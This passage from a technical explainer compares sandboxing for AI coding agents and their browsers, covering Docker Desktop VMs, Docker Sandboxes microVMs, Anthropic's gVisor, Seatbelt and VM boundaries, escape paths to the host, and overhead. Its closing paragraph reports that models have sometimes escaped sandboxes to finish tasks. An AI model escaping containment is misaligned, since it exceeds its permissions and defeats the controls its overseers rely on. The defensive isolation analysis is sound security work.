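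### Docker Desktop's virtual machine

Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so on macOS and Windows, Docker Desktop runs them inside a virtual machine. On a Mac, a page that exploits a kernel flaw from the browser's container gains control of the virtual machine's kernel, not macOS. The attacker still has to escape the virtual machine to take over the Mac.

But Docker Desktop normally runs all her containers in the same virtual machine, so they share a kernel and a page cache. Copy Fail could therefore have spread from the browser to the agent or the shop's database on a Mac, just as it could on Linux.

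Docker Desktop can also share the developer's directories with the virtual machine so that containers can mount them. An attacker who controls the virtual machine also controls the Docker Engine inside it, and could probably use that engine to open those directories. If the shared directories include her home directory, the attacker may be able to read her SSH keys without breaking the hypervisor. Sharing only the project directory would protect the keys, but not the source code.

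### Docker's move to microVMs

Docker started with this arrangement for coding agents. *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025) announced an experimental Docker tool that ran each agent as a container inside Docker Desktop's virtual machine. Docker already planned to replace those containers with microVMs, and did so when it launched Docker Sandboxes in April 2026.

Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains the company's choice of microVMs. Coding agents often build and run their own containers, which requires a Docker Engine. An agent with access to the host's engine effectively controls the host, and running a second engine inside an ordinary container requires privileges that weaken the isolation. A microVM can run a private engine without either problem. Docker also considered V8 isolates, which separate programs inside one JavaScript engine, but rejected them partly because people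 find security flaws in V8 more often than in mature hypervisors. Chrome runs web page scripts in V8, so the frequency of these flaws is also a reason to put a strong boundary around a browser.

Docker then wrote its own VMM. Firecracker, the best-known VMM for microVMs, runs only on Linux, while many developers use macOS or Windows. Docker's VMM uses the virtualization built into each operating system. It is security-critical, and because it is new, outside researchers have had much less time to examine it than Firecracker.

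The shop's browser doesn't need to start containers, so Docker's main reason for choosing microVMs doesn't apply to it. Docker's *Architecture* page recommends ordinary containers for "lightweight packaging without Docker access", which describes a browser container well. The only remaining reason to run the browser in a microVM is the risk of kernel flaws such as Copy Fail.

Docker's announcement says a sandbox has "no path back to the host", but Docker's *Isolation layers* describes several:

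- **The project.** By default, `sbx run` shares the current directory, Git hooks included. With the `--clone` option, the agent works on a private copy and the original is read-only. The agent can still read everything in the original, including a settings file that Git ignores, so the shop's database password remains exposed.
- **SSH logins.** The private keys stay on the laptop, but by default any process in the sandbox can ask the developer's SSH agent to log in with them.
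- **The clipboard.** A process in the sandbox can put text there, which the developer might later paste into a terminal.
- **Local MCP servers.** Docker runs these on the host, outside the microVM.

The last path matters most for a browser. If the developer registers Playwright MCP as a local server, its browser runs on the laptop. If she registers the Docker version, the browser runs in a container on the laptop's own Docker Engine. Either way, the agent is inside a microVM, but the browser that opens the documentation page is not.

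Starting the browser inside the microVM avoids this but runs it in the same guest as the agent. The agent's account has administrator rights in the guest through `sudo`, because Docker relies on the hypervisor and doesn't separate programs inside the guest. If the browser runs under that account with `--no-sandbox`, a compromised renderer can take over the guest and change the shop's source code. The developer can instead run the browser in a container on the sandbox's private engine, with the same options as before. This separates the browser from the agent again, although the two again share a kernel, this time the guest's.

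### Anthropic's three boundaries

Anthropic uses a different boundary in each of three products. In claude.ai, its chat service, the model's code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a filesystem that lasts for one session. The code can't access the user's computer, so the boundary mainly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates customers from one another.

Claude Code works on the developer's own files, and its optional command sandbox uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap on the host's kernel. Both tools start quickly and don't need a second operating system. Anthropic accepts the weaker boundary partly because developers can usually read a shell command and judge whether to allow it. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

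Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge shell commands, so Anthropic gave it a full virtual machine. The guest can access only the folder the user selected and Cowork's settings folder on the host computer. The host enforces two of the six main isolation mechanisms, and those two would still work even if an attacker gained root inside the guest.

At first, Cowork ran the whole agent in the virtual machine, so it stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent program to the host and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem. Anthropic says the change had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code. It also moved local MCP servers to the host, so a browser started by one of them runs outside the virtual machine, as it does with Docker Sandboxes.

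The virtual machine had another drawback for companies. Security software on an employee's computer can't inspect the programs inside it, which appear as a single closed process. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring. A compromised browser in a microVM would be equally hard to notice from the host unless the developer exported its logs.

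### What a separate kernel costs

Published figures for microVMs are encouraging, but none of those cited here comes from a browser test. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), a post about moving a blog with Claude Code, quotes Firecracker's specification of a 125-millisecond start and less than 5 MB of extra memory per microVM. Docker says its own sandboxes start in seconds but gives no exact figure. Browser Use starts its microVMs in under a second and suspends them between requests, so an idle one costs almost nothing.

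In the same post, a software build took 104.6 seconds on the host and 88.6 seconds in a Docker sandbox, a difference the author attributes to normal variation. The result suggests that the sandbox's microVM added little overhead, but the author used a Mac, where Docker normally runs builds in a virtual machine. The test therefore probably compared two virtual machines and can't show how much speed a Linux user would lose by switching from plain containers to microVMs.

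The author also spent 30 minutes on a build error that appeared only in the sandbox, because the sandbox's kernel used 16 KB memory pages and one library assumed 4 KB. A browser image could have similar problems, so the developer should test it on the machine where she plans to use it.

A Docker sandbox is likely to use more memory than Firecracker's 5 MB figure, which leaves out the guest's own memory. Each sandbox also runs its own Docker Engine. Sandboxes don't share image layers, so three of them store the same browser image three times. Docker's documentation acknowledges the higher resource overhead, although its announcement says of the design that "There is no tradeoff". Docker's *Run agents safely, local to cloud* gives a price of $0.14 an hour for two processors and 4 GB of memory in Docker's cloud, which is close to the limits on the shop's browser container. An eight-hour day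 would cost $1.12.

How much gVisor or a microVM slows a page probably depends on what the page does. Both run scripts directly on the processor, so long calculations should take about as long as usual. gVisor adds work to each system call, and Chromium makes many of them as its processes exchange messages, so complicated pages may load more slowly. If the sandbox can't use the host's graphics hardware, Chromium has to draw 3D scenes in software, which is slower. The shop's container already runs with `--disable-gpu`, so this would make little difference there.

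The developer can get better figures from her own shop. Her launcher already waits for the browser to respond at `/json/version`, so it can record how long that takes. She can then time 20 loads of the same page and note the peak memory. On a Linux host with gVisor installed, she can repeat the test under it by adding `--runtime=runsc` to `docker run`.

She should also open `chrome://sandbox` in each environment. A microVM has a full Linux kernel, so Chromium's sandbox should work there if the guest allows user namespaces. Inside a container on the guest's Docker Engine, the sandbox needs the same seccomp profile as before. In gVisor, the sandbox works only if gVisor implements the namespaces, `chroot` and seccomp features that Chromium uses. Starting the browser successfully with `--no-sandbox` doesn't prove that it does.

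A separate kernel also weakens the main objection to using Chromium's sandbox in Docker, which is that user namespaces expose more kernel code. In a microVM, that code is in the guest kernel, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it takes control of the guest but still has to get past the VMM or hypervisor. This leaves little reason to disable Chromium's sandbox in a microVM.

### When a plain container is enough

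A plain container is a reasonable choice for the testing browser, which opens only the shop, holds only a test account and can connect only to the relay. To reach the laptop, an attacker would have to get hostile code into the shop's pages, for example through the layout package, and then exploit both a renderer flaw and a kernel flaw. Each additional boundary adds software to update and ways for the browser to fail to start.

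Browser Use similarly runs the same image in ordinary Docker containers for development and evaluations, and in microVMs for customers. Docker's post on autonomous workloads recommends plain containers for code that a team has written and reviewed, and hardened containers for agents when a person checks every step. It reserves microVMs for agents that work unsupervised.

Containers use few resources, but their security depends on prompt updates to the kernel, Docker and Chrome. The developer can update Docker without restarting her laptop, so for many users updating it was the quickest defense against Copy Fail. But Docker's first rule against the flaw arrived two days after the disclosure. Before then, anyone who knew of the flaw could have used it against a fully updated host.

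That delay matters most on a server with many customers. If their browsers run in plain containers, a single kernel flaw can expose all of them, and an attacker can sign up as a customer. A developer with one laptop and no valuable data on it is a less attractive target, but open browsing increases her risk because the reading browser runs code from sites that neither she nor the agent has seen.

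Kernel flaws may also become more common. InfoQ quotes Casey Ellis of the security company Bugcrowd as saying that Theori turned to AI for exploit development because "the math now favours it". If he is right, other researchers and attackers will do the same, and rules written after each disclosure will offer less protection.

The agent itself can also try to escape. Researchers have tested whether models can break out of containers, and Anthropic reports that its own models have sometimes escaped a sandbox to complete a task. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight therefore has a stronger reason to use a microVM than one who watches an agent fix a button, even if both agents open the same pages.
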